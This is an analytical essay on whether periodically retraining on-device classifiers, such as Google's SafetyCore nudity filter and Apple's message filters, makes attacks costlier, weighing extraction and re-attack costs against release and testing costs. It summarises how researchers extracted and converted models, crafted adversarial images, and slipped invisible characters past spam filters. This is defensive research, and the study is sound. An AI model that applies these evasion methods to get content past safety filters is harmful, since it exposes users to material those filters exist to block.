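# Cost asymmetry between re-extracting a model and retraining it

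## Why would a company keep replacing a classifier it has put on people's devices?

A classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into categories, such as explicit and harmless images, or promotional and personal text messages. How it sorts them depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model's answers match a large set of labelled examples. A company can keep the weights on its own servers, where users have to send their data, or it can ship the weights to users' phones and computers, which then store and run the model. This is called an on-device model.

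A modern phone carries many classifiers. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) found 320 model files on one virtual test device running iOS 26.1, Apple's phone software. Some filter text messages, and others rank contacts or analyse photographs.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", the security field's name for a survey), give three reasons for companies to run models on people's devices: private data stays on the phone, answers come faster because nothing travels to a server, and the feature works without a connection. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, add that regulation in fields like health care and finance often limits the transfer of sensitive data to outside servers. Privacy is probably the deciding reason for a filter that looks at people's private photographs, since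 the alternative is to upload everyone's pictures.

The drawback of putting a classifier on people's phones is that whoever holds the phone also holds the model. Extraction means obtaining a usable copy of a model, either by taking its file from a device or by training an imitation on its answers. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier survey, sorts the routes by where the attacker gets in: the app's package, the device's memory, the signals that leak from the hardware while the model runs, or the model's answers to chosen questions. Encryption protects the package better than the memory, because an ordinary phone has to decrypt the weights before using them.

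Many owners do not encrypt their models. Agyemang and colleagues examined 1,137 model files and related data from Apple's systems and found readable weights in 368. On Android, *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites Sun and colleagues, who found that 41% of apps with machine learning did not protect their models, and that models could still be extracted from 66% of those that did. If the two samples are comparable, models could be extracted from about four in five of these apps.

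### What a copy is good for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model misclassify it. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls making such inputs an evasion attack. It distinguishes white-box attacks, where the attacker has full knowledge of the model, from black-box attacks, where the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and read the answers.

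Extraction moves the attacker most of the way from the second position to the first. An attacker who has the weights can calculate which small change to an image would shift the model's score the most, make that change, and repeat the process as many times as needed without anyone seeing the failed attempts. A company that runs its classifier on a server can count queries, slow them down and look for suspicious patterns, so researchers who attack such systems try to use few queries. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack on an Android malware detector that needed 77 queries on average, where older methods took more than 1,000.

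In a 2024 experiment that the same survey reports, researchers converted models from real Android apps into a form that allows these calculations. White-box attacks then succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% for ordinary black-box attacks. An attacker who lacks the exact weights can sometimes use a similar model instead. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, found publicly available models that closely resembled those inside ten Android apps, and used them to fool all ten.

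An attacker can also use one extracted copy against everyone who has the same model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this a cross-node attack in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*. The attacker takes apart the app on their own phone and uses what they learn to attack other people's phones without ever touching them. Agyemang and colleagues compared three copies of one text-message filter, from iPhone, iPad and test-device software. The files were identical, and a set of messages altered in the same way produced identical outputs on all three.

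Huang and colleagues point out that copying a model is not enough for a workable attack, because the attacker still has to get the altered input into the victim's model, and on a phone the user normally decides what goes in. This is a real obstacle to attacking, say, an app that diagnoses skin conditions from the user's own camera. It is a much smaller obstacle for a filter, which judges material that strangers send, and it disappears if the phone's owner is the one trying to get past the filter.

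### Few defences deal with evasion

Most research on protecting on-device models is about theft. Tsiatsikas and colleagues collected 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defences, all from 2019 to 2025. Adversarial attacks were the largest group of attack papers, with six. By the survey's count, 27 of the defences protect intellectual property and none targets adversarial attacks.

Huang and colleagues classify defences differently but reach nearly the same conclusion. Their categories are obfuscation (disguising the model's structure and weights), authorization (making the model work only inside its own app), trusted execution environments (running it in a sealed-off part of the processor) and watermarking (marking it so that the owner can prove a theft). They credit only software obfuscation, represented by three tools, with any effect on adversarial attacks. At least two of the three also appear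 in the other survey, as protection against model stealing. So the two surveys' counts of tools that defend against adversarial attacks, zero and three, differ more in labelling than in fact. The tools hinder evasion by hiding the model, so they stop helping once someone finds it. One of them, DynaMO, cut weight extraction from 99% to 53%.

The zero covers only work specific to phones and other small devices, which is what Tsiatsikas and colleagues searched for, and more general methods exist. NIST considers adversarial training, certified methods and formal methods the most promising. Adversarial training means making adversarial examples during training and teaching the model the right answers to them. It makes the model somewhat less accurate, and Zhang and colleagues argue that it stops working once the attacker has the trained model and can design inputs around whatever the model learned.

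What neither survey has is a category for replacing the model.

### The case for rotation

Rotation means periodically replacing a deployed model with a newly trained version to disrupt attacks on the old one. It is a form of what security researchers call moving-target defense, in which a system is changed repeatedly so that an attacker's knowledge of it becomes outdated. The company tries to shorten the time that a copy of the model is useful to an attacker, rather than prevent the copying.

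Replacing the classifier could weaken an existing attack because an adversarial example exploits one model's particular boundary between two categories. A new training run with different data or settings moves that boundary, so an image that had just crossed the old one may not fool the new model. How often this happens has to be measured. Adversarial examples made on one model quite often fool another, which is called transfer, so an update may leave part of the old attack intact. The survival share (s) is the fraction of an old attack's value that remains after an update, before the attacker does any new work, and it must be low for rotation to work.

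There is some evidence that replacing a classifier helps against attackers who have extracted it. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) describes extracting the classifier that Google's SafetyCore service uses to detect nudity on Android phones, and mentions in passing that adversarial examples may not transfer to new versions. Zhang and colleagues tried several existing defences on a small neural network against an attacker who had a copy of it, and all failed except retraining the model with different settings. They call retraining "the only effective but costly solution", which could be quoted both for and against replacing a classifier.

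Zhang and colleagues considered different models on different devices at the same time, so the attacker does not see the victim's version. With rotation, however, every phone receives the new version, including the attacker's own.

Apple already has three ways to deliver models to its devices, according to Agyemang and colleagues. Some models come with the operating system and change only when it does, while two other channels deliver models separately. There is little sign that Apple uses them for rotation. Four text-filter files from an old iPhone on iOS 16.7 were byte-for-byte identical to files on the iOS 26.1 test device. This is weak evidence against rotation, since a newer model could have arrived by a separate channel.

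### The economic objection

The obvious complaint about rotation is that it wears out the wrong side. Written out, it runs:

1. An attacker can extract each new version, just as they extracted the last.
2. Doing so costs them little.
3. Retraining, testing and shipping a new version costs the company a lot.
4. So frequent updates burden the defender more than the attacker.

The argument depends on two costs. The release cost (R) is what the defender pays to retrain, test and ship one new version. The re-attack cost (K) is what the attacker pays to extract that version and make attacks that work on it.

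The first three statements are empirical, and the evidence for them is uneven. The first is well supported because many models are stored on devices in readable form, though a company could make it false by moving its classifier into secure hardware. The second and third are about costs, and the fact that someone once extracted a model is very little evidence of what it would cost to do it again.

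Much of the confusion comes from treating three different costs as one. The first is the cost of the initial extraction, when someone has to find the model, work out its format and build tools to open it. Apple's compiled model files, for instance, do not load in the standard desktop software, so Agyemang and colleagues had to write a three-stage converter before they could run any of them. The second is the cost of repeat extraction, which means running the existing tools on the next file. The converter produced 155 working models, though it did not work on every file. The third is the cost of developing the model originally, including research, data collection and failed designs. Nayan and colleagues are referring to this when they write that a leaked model gives away its owner's research and development cost. It matters a great deal to a company worried about competitors, but a thief gets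 the benefit with the first copy, and no later update takes it back.

Only the cost of repeat extraction matters in judging rotation. By the time the second version ships, the attacker has already paid for the first extraction and the company for the original development. Using the cost of the first extraction for K makes rotation look stronger than it is, while counting the original development again in every R makes it look hopeless.

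The smartcard industry has made the same separation for years. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) requires evaluators to rate an attack twice, once for "identification" (demonstrating it for the first time) and once for "exploitation" (repeating it, for example after someone has published a script). GlobalPlatform (2026), a standards body for secure chips, notes that general-purpose security evaluation combines the two. In a worked example by Thiebeauld (2015), an expert needed up to a month and closely held knowledge of the design to recover an encryption key from a secure chip for the first time, while someone proficient but not expert could repeat the attack in less than a day using public information.

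Classifiers may not show the same ratio. The second smartcard chip is the same product as the first, but a new version of a model might come in a new format or with new protection, which would raise the cost of repeat extraction part of the way back to that of a first extraction. K also includes the cost of reworking the adversarial examples and checking that they succeed, so it can be substantial even if copying the file is free.

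But if the costs are as the objection claims, Statement 4 follows, as long as "burden" means money spent per version. Rotation could still be worthwhile, because each side weighs its spending against its own stakes. In an invented example, a release costs the company $200,000, reworking the attack costs $5,000, and a working attack earns $3,000 before the next release. The company spends forty times as much as the attacker, but the attacker loses $2,000 a round and has reason to stop. Rotation is worth the money to the company if the attacks would have done more than $200,000 of harm per release. If the attacker instead earns $50,000 a round, it makes a $45,000 profit and has reason to continue.

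Time matters as well as money. The attack delay (d) is the time from a version's release to the first working attack on it. If the delay is three weeks and the company ships a new version every two weeks, the company replaces each version before anyone has a working attack on it, however much either side has spent. This assumes that devices install updates promptly and that nothing from the old attack carries over to the new version.

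## What does it cost an attacker to start again after an update?

The re-attack cost (K) covers everything an attacker does between the arrival of a new version and the first input that gets past it. The attacker has to obtain the version, recover the model from it, convert the model into a form that allows white-box calculations, craft adversarial examples, and deliver them. Part of this work carries over from one version to the next.

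| Stage | Paid once | Paid for each version |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the version | A device, and sometimes an account | Waiting for the update |
| Recover the model | Learning where the app keeps it and how to get past any encryption | Running the same search, unless the protection has changed |
| Convert it | Finding or building a converter | Running the converter and checking the result |
| Craft attacks | Writing the program and working out what the model's outputs mean | Computer time and tests |
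| Deliver them | Finding a way to reach the filter | Sending new files, making new objects or updating customers' software |

The more the company changes, the more of the work in the middle column an attacker has to repeat. Retraining gives the model new weights, but if the file keeps its format and its place in the app, the tools that read the old weights will also read the new ones.

### SafetyCore

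Google introduced SafetyCore in November 2024. Google Messages uses it to classify images on the phone, and blurs those that look explicit. Guyomard and colleagues took its model through all five stages, so their attack is a good guide to what work an attacker would have to repeat after an update.

Obtaining the model took an ordinary phone, a Google Pixel 6. The model was found by static analysis, which means examining an app's files without running the app. It was quick to spot because it was unencrypted and in the TensorFlow Lite format, whose files carry a standard identifier.

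Such formats are common because most companies use one of a few existing inference engines, the software that loads a model file and performs its calculations. Writing a fast engine for every kind of processor is a lot of work, and most of the existing ones are open source. Anyone who builds an attack tool for one engine can use it on every app that relies on that engine. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts TensorFlow Lite's share at nearly half of all apps with deep learning.

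SafetyCore's model needed conversion because its format does not support gradients (the calculations that show how a change to each pixel would affect the result) and stores the weights as rounded 8-bit numbers. Other researchers had already published REOM, a tool that deals with both problems. Guyomard and colleagues used it to build a copy with approximate full-precision weights, and saw no significant difference between the copy and the original.

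They then had to work out what the model's four output scores meant, so they examined its structure and gave it sample pictures. The attack program took fewer than 30 lines of code and would also work on other image models. They used it to alter three harmless pictures so that Google Messages blurred them all. The same method can also get explicit images past the filter, though they chose not to illustrate that.

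One model served all Android devices, an arrangement that *Mind Your Boundaries* (2026) describes as usual. Giving each device its own variant would raise the attacker's costs, but the defender would have to pay for the variants.

Guyomard and colleagues attacked a single version and did not report how long it took. If the next version had the same format and the same four outputs, an attacker would have to find the new file, run the converter, run the program and check the results. This would probably take someone who has done it before less than a day. A change of format could take much longer. At the time, Guyomard and colleagues knew of no tool for converting models from ExecuTorch, a newer format, so a switch to it would have forced an attacker to write one. The attacker could then use that converter on every later release in the same format.

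### Is there a measured repeat?

In an older case, Apple announced in August 2021 that iPhones would check photographs against a database of known child abuse images. The check used NeuralHash, a model that turns each picture into a short code (so it is not strictly a classifier). Within two weeks a developer found a copy of NeuralHash in software that Apple had already released, and published a way to convert it. Others soon produced pairs of unrelated pictures with the same code. Apple replied that this was not the final version and later dropped the plan, so nobody had to extract a second version and the effort of doing so could not be measured.

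Agyemang and colleagues came closest to repeating an extraction. They ran one converter over 855 compiled files from several releases of Apple's systems, which produced their 155 working models. Another 566 files lacked the program text that the converter reads and ran through Apple's own software instead. The remaining 134 failed in various ways.

Eleven of those failures came from copies of three models, which failed on every platform where the researchers tried them. An attacker can therefore expect tools that work on one version of a model to work on the next, but tools that fail will probably keep failing until someone repairs them. The researchers did not record how many hours each release took, so these results are evidence that tools carry over but only indirect evidence about K.

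### How often can attackers recover a model?

SafetyCore's model was easy to recover, and studies of app stores suggest that this is common. In the first large study, *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and Lu (2020) collected 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that used on-device machine learning. Of these, 602 (the 41% mentioned earlier) did not protect their models at all.

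Sun and colleagues' 66% success rate with protected apps came from dynamic analysis, running the app and copying the model from memory. They report that the 18 distinct models they extracted this way affect 347 apps, or 43% of those with protected models. The 66% therefore probably describes the apps they tested, not every protected app in the sample. Adding the 347 apps to the 602 unprotected ones gives about 65% of all the apps with machine learning, rather than the four in five that the 66% figure implies. Sharing also reduces an attacker's work, since one popular model, once extracted, can be used against many apps.

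*DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) reports a higher figure, 82.73%. *NeuroDeX* describes this as the share of models that the DeMistify tool could execute, but the original paper counts apps (1,250 of 1,511). The figure measures success at running models through their apps' own code, not at copying model files. DeMistify finds the functions through which an app calls its model, then writes a script that runs them on any input the attacker chooses. This gives the attacker unlimited answers from the model without necessarily revealing its weights.

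DeMistify succeeded with 68% of the apps that had plaintext models, 45% of those with encrypted models and, surprisingly, 92% of those with models in custom formats. This is because a custom format can stop someone from reading the file, but the app must still be able to run the model, which DeMistify exploits.

Ren and colleagues took an average of 8.42 seconds to screen an app and 63.27 seconds to generate a script. Both steps are automatic, so an attacker could repeat them for every release. But the researchers had first removed apps that crashed or showed no relevant service, which took a person at least seven minutes per app. The success rate would be lower for an unfiltered sample. The apps also date from September 2021.

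Nayan and colleagues looked at about 210,000 Android apps from 2020 onwards and obtained 16,500 models. They could extract 48.81% of these directly from the app packages, or 33.83% if each distinct model counts once. The rate rose over the four years they studied, despite the published research on protecting models.

They were much less successful with encrypted models. They chose ten and tried to copy them from memory with Sun and colleagues' tool, but got no complete, useful model. Some apps blocked the tool or never ran the model. Others required a phone number from a particular country or a local bank account. Ten is a small sample, but in a pilot study reported in *THEMIS*, the same approach failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. *THEMIS* then added a way to fill in missing information by tracing what the app did as it ran. The finished system extracted, modified and reinstalled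 models in 327 of 403 apps (81%), though that total includes both encrypted and unencrypted models.

Old tools also stop working. Nayan and colleagues gave two graduate students in cybersecurity up to a week to reproduce each published project. Many attempts failed because of missing components and outdated software, and projects more than five years old were the hardest to reproduce. So the "paid once" column in the table is slightly optimistic, because an attacker who wants to keep up with releases for years has to maintain the tools as well as run them.

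### Crafting the attack

An attack can still be difficult when the attacker has the weights. *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps* (2022) reports that standard attack programs worked directly on only 6.53% of the 245 models tested, which came from real apps. The researchers raised this to 47.35% through steps that included building suitable datasets and training substitute models where they could not use the original.

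The 89% success rate reported in 2024 for white-box attacks on converted models is very different from the earlier figure. The two figures come from different samples and tests, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of progress. But REOM, the converter used on SafetyCore, did not exist in 2022, so the earlier researchers had to solve the conversion problem themselves, while later attackers could download the tool.

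An attacker has to do most of this work only once. It includes learning how the app resizes and adjusts an image before the model sees it, what the outputs mean, and which alterations people will not notice. All of that knowledge still applies to a retrained model with the same inputs and outputs. The attacker then has to compute each new example, which takes computer time, and do some testing on a phone.

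An attacker who needs only one image to get past a filter has little to redo. One who wants thousands of altered images has to process them all again, but can automate this. The number of images therefore affects K less than one might expect, unless a person has to inspect each result.

### Imitating the model through queries

If an attacker cannot get the weights, they can train an imitation on the model's answers. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, ask when this saves any money. They write the attacker's cost as

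*C* = *n* × (*p* + *c*)

where *n* is the number of inputs, *p* is the price of getting one label (the model's answer for one input), and *c* is the cost of collecting one input. The owner's cost has the same form. On this view, extraction succeeds financially if it costs less than collecting and labelling the data oneself.

For example, labelling CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of 60,000 small pictures, costs $2,400 at four cents a picture. One kind of extraction needs no real pictures but makes about 20 million queries with artificial ones, so it is cheaper than labelling only if each answer costs less than $2,400 ÷ 20,000,000, or $0.00012. An attacker who already has 3,000 pictures of the right kind can pay up to $2,400 ÷ 3,000, or 80 cents, an answer, which is twenty times the price of a label.

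The difference comes from what the attacker knows beforehand. Shafran and colleagues found that having data like the victim's mattered more than choosing queries cleverly. They conclude that the practical threat is often exaggerated because the attacker's costs are comparable to the victim's.

This conclusion is less reassuring for a model on a phone. Nobody charges the phone's owner for queries, so *p* is close to zero and the limit is time. Agyemang and colleagues found that one of Apple's text filters took 13.1 milliseconds to classify an ordinary message on their test device. At that speed, 20 million queries would take about three days, and 3,000 would take 39 seconds. Image models may be slower, but an attacker can use several devices.

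Updating the model doesn't necessarily force an attacker to collect new data either. An attacker who has collected 3,000 suitable pictures can run the same pictures through the new model and train a new imitation on its answers. In the formula, the attacker pays *c* once and *p* again for every version, and *p* is the smaller cost when the model runs on a phone.

Shafran and colleagues compare the cost of extraction with the cost of building an equivalent model. But an attacker trying to get past a filter needs only a model similar enough for adversarial examples to transfer, and will compare the cost of extracting it with what evasion is worth.

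Imitating a model is still a poor substitute for having its weights. Ren and colleagues used unlimited queries to imitate a face-analysis model in an Android app, which estimates whether a person is smiling. When the imitation was trained on 3,000 pictures, adversarial examples made on it fooled the original 11% of the time. With 24,000 pictures, the rate was 42%. An attacker who could read the model file would normally do that instead.

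### Delivery can cost more than the rest

Delivering a digital attack may cost almost nothing. A spammer who finds a new way past a message filter can use it in the next batch of messages. Delivery can still face technical limits, such as image compression. Guyomard and colleagues saved their altered images without compression because JPEG compression removes part of the alteration. If an app compresses every image before checking it, the attacker has to make alterations that survive compression and test them under the same conditions.

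Starting again can cost more when the attack uses a physical object. Suppose someone sells a printed pattern that stops a camera's classifier from recognising the wearer as a person. If an update defeats the pattern, the seller may be able to compute a new one in minutes, but then has to print it, test it under different lighting and send it to every customer. Supplying 10,000 customers can cost far more than extracting the model, and each customer has to wait for delivery.

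Software falls between these cases. An attacker can alter an app so that it changes images before they reach the model, but Huang and colleagues consider such repackaging impractical and detectable once people have the genuine app on their phones. When customers install the software willingly, as with cheats for computer games, the seller can send them a new version over the internet. This costs little per customer, but the seller still has to test the update and deal with complaints.

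How much an attacker keeps after an update also depends on when the filter runs. A message filter checks each message on arrival, so a later model update does not undo a successful delivery. But if the company rescans stored images after each update, an old adversarial example may stop working, and the attacker may be unable to replace the file.

### How much of an old attack survives?

The survival share (s) measures what an attacker has left before doing any of this work. If an attacker has 1,000 altered images of equal value and 300 of them still get past the new model, s is 0.3. If the images differ in value and those 300 are the most valuable, s is higher. Passing a few old test images through a new model would therefore give only a rough estimate of s.

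No one seems to have published a measurement of s for successive versions of a deployed on-device classifier. Guyomard and colleagues did not test their altered images on a later version. The available evidence is about related models and suggests that similarity between models makes a large difference.

*Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) examines companies that keep a large model private and publish a compressed version for phones. In tests on 19 neural networks, the large model was up to 100 times more vulnerable when the attacker had the small one, and the effect was greater when the two models were more similar. The paper proposes a defence called similarity unpairing, which trains the small model a little further so that it behaves less like the large one. This reduced the transfer of attacks between them by up to 90%.

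An old version and its replacement are comparable to a compressed copy and its original. If the company makes each release by briefly training the previous one on new data, the two models will probably be similar and many old attacks will still work. Training from scratch, or deliberately making the new model different from the old one, should give a lower s. But "up to" figures are best cases, and a compressed copy probably resembles its original more than a separately trained replacement resembles the old version.

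Many developers adapt a public model to their own task. In *Smart App Attack* (2022), researchers identified the public model behind each app's model, built a similar model from it, and used that to prepare attacks that succeeded against 38 of 53 Android apps (71.7%). Replacing the adapted model with another built from the same public model might do little to stop such an attacker.

Some attacks hardly depend on the weights. Agyemang and colleagues inserted invisible characters between the letters of text messages. This changed the verdict of Apple's Indian-English filter on 13 of 20 messages and that of the US-English filter, which has a different design, on 14 of 20. (The second figure is an approximate upper bound, since the researchers had to substitute for a missing part of Apple's system.) Retraining either filter in the usual way might leave most of this attack intact. Removing invisible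 characters before classification would probably work better and would not require a new model.

An old attack can also give the attacker a head start, even if it doesn't survive the update. An image that no longer fools the filter may still be close to one that does, and an old imitation may need only a little more training. This lowers K without raising s. The saving would be small with a model like SafetyCore's, because crafting an attack already takes little effort. It would matter more to an attacker who has to pay for each query or has trouble extracting the new version.

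### What makes the repeat expensive?

The most obvious defense is to run the whole model in secure hardware, a sealed-off part of the processor. Copying ordinary memory then no longer reveals the model, so the attacker has to break the hardware or fall back on queries. But an attacker who finds a flaw in the chip may be able to use it on every later model, until the company fixes the flaw or people replace their phones. Secure hardware therefore hinders the first extraction more than later ones.

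Protecting only part of a model is weaker than protecting all of it. Huang and colleagues describe ArrowMatch, an attack on language models whose owners had sealed off part of the calculation and disguised the weights outside that part. The attack recovered the private weights by comparing the disguised weights with those of public models. An attacker could use the same method after an update, as long as the company still started from the same public model and used the same kind of disguise.

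Changing the protection scheme itself is a more promising form of rotation. Huang and colleagues call model stealing "far from trivial" when developers use their own encryption and inference software. An attacker mostly has to work out a custom scheme only once if it stays the same. But if the company changes it with each release in a way that existing tools cannot handle, the attacker has to repeat part of the reverse engineering. Changing only the encryption key would not have this effect, because a tool that captures the model after the app decrypts it works with any key.

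Bans can raise K too, but only where the company can see the attacker's activity. It cannot ban someone for experimenting offline with a copied model, but it can close the account that sends the resulting messages, so that the attacker needs another phone number or device. Account checks can also block extraction, even when they exist for another purpose, as the trouble Nayan and colleagues had with phone numbers and bank accounts shows. If the company bans the account after each detected attack, the attacker has to buy a new one each time, which turns a one-time cost into a recurring one.

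None of these researchers measured K, but a rough estimate is possible for digital attacks. If a skilled person needs two to eight hours to repeat a SafetyCore-style attack, at $100 an hour, K is between $200 and $800. For a harder case, Nayan and colleagues gave two students one week for each project. If both worked full-time at $50 an hour, that comes to $4,000 per project, and the students often failed. Both wages are guesses, and neither figure includes accounts or physical delivery. Models in well-designed secure hardware could cost far more to extract again.

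### AI agents and the price of repetition

Most of that estimate is labour, which AI is likely to reduce. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes the agency's warning that AI was making attackers faster and more persistent, letting them work at a larger scale, and reducing their costs. The agency attributed this largely to widely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, likewise calls gains in speed, scale and efficiency "highly likely".

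These statements are about attacks on organisations' networks, so they are only indirect evidence about classifiers. But Martin reports that the NCSC also said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that offered no new capability. Extracting the next version of a model is similar work, because the attacker already has a working method and needs someone to apply it to a slightly different file and fix whatever breaks.

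More direct evidence comes from models that developers compile into program code, which leaves no ordinary model file to copy. Huang and colleagues describe REDLC, which uses machine learning to analyse such code and rebuild a model that an attacker can train further. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that reconstruction methods of this kind can recover models almost perfectly. REDLC is a specialised system rather than a general AI agent, but it automates work that would otherwise need an expert in reverse engineering.

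If an agent could do the two to eight hours of work in the easier example, most of the $200 to $800 would disappear, leaving the cost of computing and of a person's time to check the result. The attack delay (d) would probably shrink too, since an agent can watch for updates and start at once. The seller of printed patterns would save much less, because most of their costs are printing and postage.

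## What does it cost the defender to retrain, test and ship a new version?

The release cost (R) covers data and labels, computing, testing, distribution, and the risk of shipping something broken. Budgets rarely list that risk separately, but if one release in 1,000 does $5 million of damage, the risk adds an average of $5,000 to the cost of each release.

The cost of rotation includes only the extra releases. A spam filter needs regular updates anyway, because spam changes. If a company already ships a new version every month and moves to every two weeks, rotation accounts for 14 of its 26 releases a year.

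### Computing and labels

Training a small image classifier became cheap years ago. In October 2017, reaching a set accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs, cost $1,112.64, according to Stanford DAWN, a research project that ran a public contest in fast training. In March 2020, a team at Alibaba Cloud reached the same accuracy for $7.43.

Bigger jobs cost hundreds of dollars. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) gives the cost of training a vision transformer, a common design for image models, on a much larger collection called ImageNet-21k. Training would take three and a half days on eight older processors and cost $981. Nvidia's A100 chips are about 3.5 times as fast, so they would need 192 chip-hours, at a cost of about $778. The newer H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge,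 With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Even if an H100 were no faster than an A100, the job would now cost $526. Continuing to train the old model instead of starting again would roughly halve that.

Adapting an existing model is cheaper still. *Kernel-Based Steering of CLIP with Vision-Language Model Preferences* (2026) adapts CLIP, a widely used image model, to new criteria for judging pictures. Training took between 67 and 181 minutes on one workstation graphics card, depending on the model's size. At the H100's hourly price, which is probably too high for that card, a run would cost $3 to $8. A company will usually do several runs to find good settings, but even 20 runs at $8 would cost $160. According to project documentation hosted by Mintlify, training a language model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $72 in early 2026.

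Labels can cost more than the computing. Shafran and colleagues used a price of four cents a picture, at which 50,000 new labels cost $2,000. Many companies now have a large AI model do the labelling. The CLIP project budgeted for 44,450 judgments, each comparing two pictures. At 300 to 700 tokens per judgment (tokens are the units AI companies use to charge for text and images), that comes to 13 to 31 million tokens. These labels would cost $13 to $31 at an illustrative $1 per million tokens, compared with $1,778 for human judgments at four cents each. Checking the result took another 31,125 judgments, so testing used about 41% of the total labelling budget.

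Four cents is also too low for difficult material, where someone has to decide whether a medical photograph or a painting counts as explicit. A cheap label from a person or a model is not much use if it doesn't match the company's policy.

### A retrained model makes new mistakes

Testing costs more than training because a new model can be as accurate as the old one and still behave differently. Training starts from random weights and shows the model its examples in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Two runs with different seeds can produce models that make the same number of errors but on different inputs.

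In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) define a negative flip as an input that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of tested inputs that are negative flips. They compared two large image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. Each was right on 78.3% of ImageNet's test pictures, but they differed on 10.4%. If the differences were split evenly, replacing one model with the other would produce a negative flip rate of 5.2%.

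Suppose 10 million phones each make ten decisions a day, 100 million in total. At a flip rate of 1%, an update introduces a million new mistakes a day. If overall accuracy stays the same, it also corrects a million old ones, so the company's average figures don't change. But a user whose bank messages now go to the spam folder is worse off, even if the update helped someone else.

Whether a 1% flip rate is realistic depends on the classifier's accuracy. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, which makes errors and therefore flips common. A two-category filter with 99% accuracy can't have a flip rate above 1%, because every negative flip is one of the new model's errors. Yan and colleagues found that a small model retrained on the same data produced about 30% as many flips as two unrelated models of the same accuracy would. If that ratio held for a filter, a 1% flip rate would correspond to an accuracy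 of about 96.5%.

Krisiloff (2019) reports in *Churning Out Machine Learning Models* that the security company FireEye retrained a classifier that separates malware from harmless files, and its accuracy rose from 99.10% to 99.33%. The new model still made 246 mistakes that the old one had not, a rate of 0.12%. At 100 million decisions a day, that would be 120,000 new mistakes daily.

More recent work has found higher rates. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) studies updates that add categories, which crowd the old ones and cause more flips. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) studies malware detectors that are updated step by step, because antivirus companies receive too many files to retrain on all of them each time.

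| Update | Negative flips | With training to reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Same image data, new run (Yan and colleagues) | 6.44% | 2.35% |
| Twice the image data (Yan and colleagues) | 3.98% | 2.85% |
| New image categories (Ricci and colleagues) | 9.15% | 6.02% |
| FireEye's malware classifier (Krisiloff) | 0.12% | 0.05% |
| Android malware detectors (Ghiani and colleagues) | Up to 3–6% of malware | About half |

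The Android result is itself a security problem, because the flipped files are malware that the old version caught. An attacker can exploit this without extracting the model. A spammer with 1,000 blocked messages could resend them all after each update, and at a flip rate of 3% about 30 would get through. The survival share (s) doesn't count these messages, since they had no value to the spammer before the update.

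### What testers have to do

Counting flips is fairly cheap. For a classifier with two categories, the company can run both versions on the same unlabelled inputs and label only those on which they disagree, since exactly one version must be wrong on each. Estimating a 1% flip rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 38,000 inputs. If the versions disagree on 2% of them, only 760 need labels.

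Working out which flips matter and what else they affect takes longer. Krisiloff describes a system that raises an alert if a model gives a web address a score above 0.9, or above 0.5 when the address is also on a blacklist. If the retrained model scores every .com address higher, the system starts raising false alerts, even though the model may have improved. Sift's *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?* describes the same problem at a fraud-detection company whose customers set their own rules based on its scores. A US patent, *Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2021), covers a system that compares the old and new verdicts on each file on a device and decides how to handle each mismatch. This suggests that mismatches are neither rare nor harmless.

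Testers can't save much time by predicting the flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested predictors for language models, such as the new model's confidence and how far its answers had moved from the old model's. The best predictor varied with the task and the pair of models. The paper suggests sending risky inputs back to the old model, which may suit a chatbot but would defeat the purpose of rotation, because attacks on the old model would still work whenever the system used it.

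Companies' behavior is the strongest evidence that testing is the bottleneck. Yan and colleagues, who worked at Amazon, write that companies seldom update deployed models, even though improvements are published steadily, because a changed classifier can break the systems built around it. Companies would still face that risk if computing were cheaper.

### Fewer flips may mean more surviving attacks

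A company can reduce flips during training. Yan and colleagues' method, focal distillation, penalises the new model for departing from the old model's outputs, especially on examples the old model got right. This cut the flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% with almost no loss of accuracy. Averaging 16 models cut the rate to 1.70%, but a phone would then have to run all 16.

Focal distillation reduces flips by making the new model resemble the old one. The research on compressed models found that attacks transfer better between similar models, so a release with fewer flips may well have a higher survival share. This is a drawback for rotation, which needs two versions that agree on ordinary inputs but disagree on adversarial ones. Yan and colleagues did not test whether old adversarial examples still worked on their new models, so the size of this trade-off is unknown.

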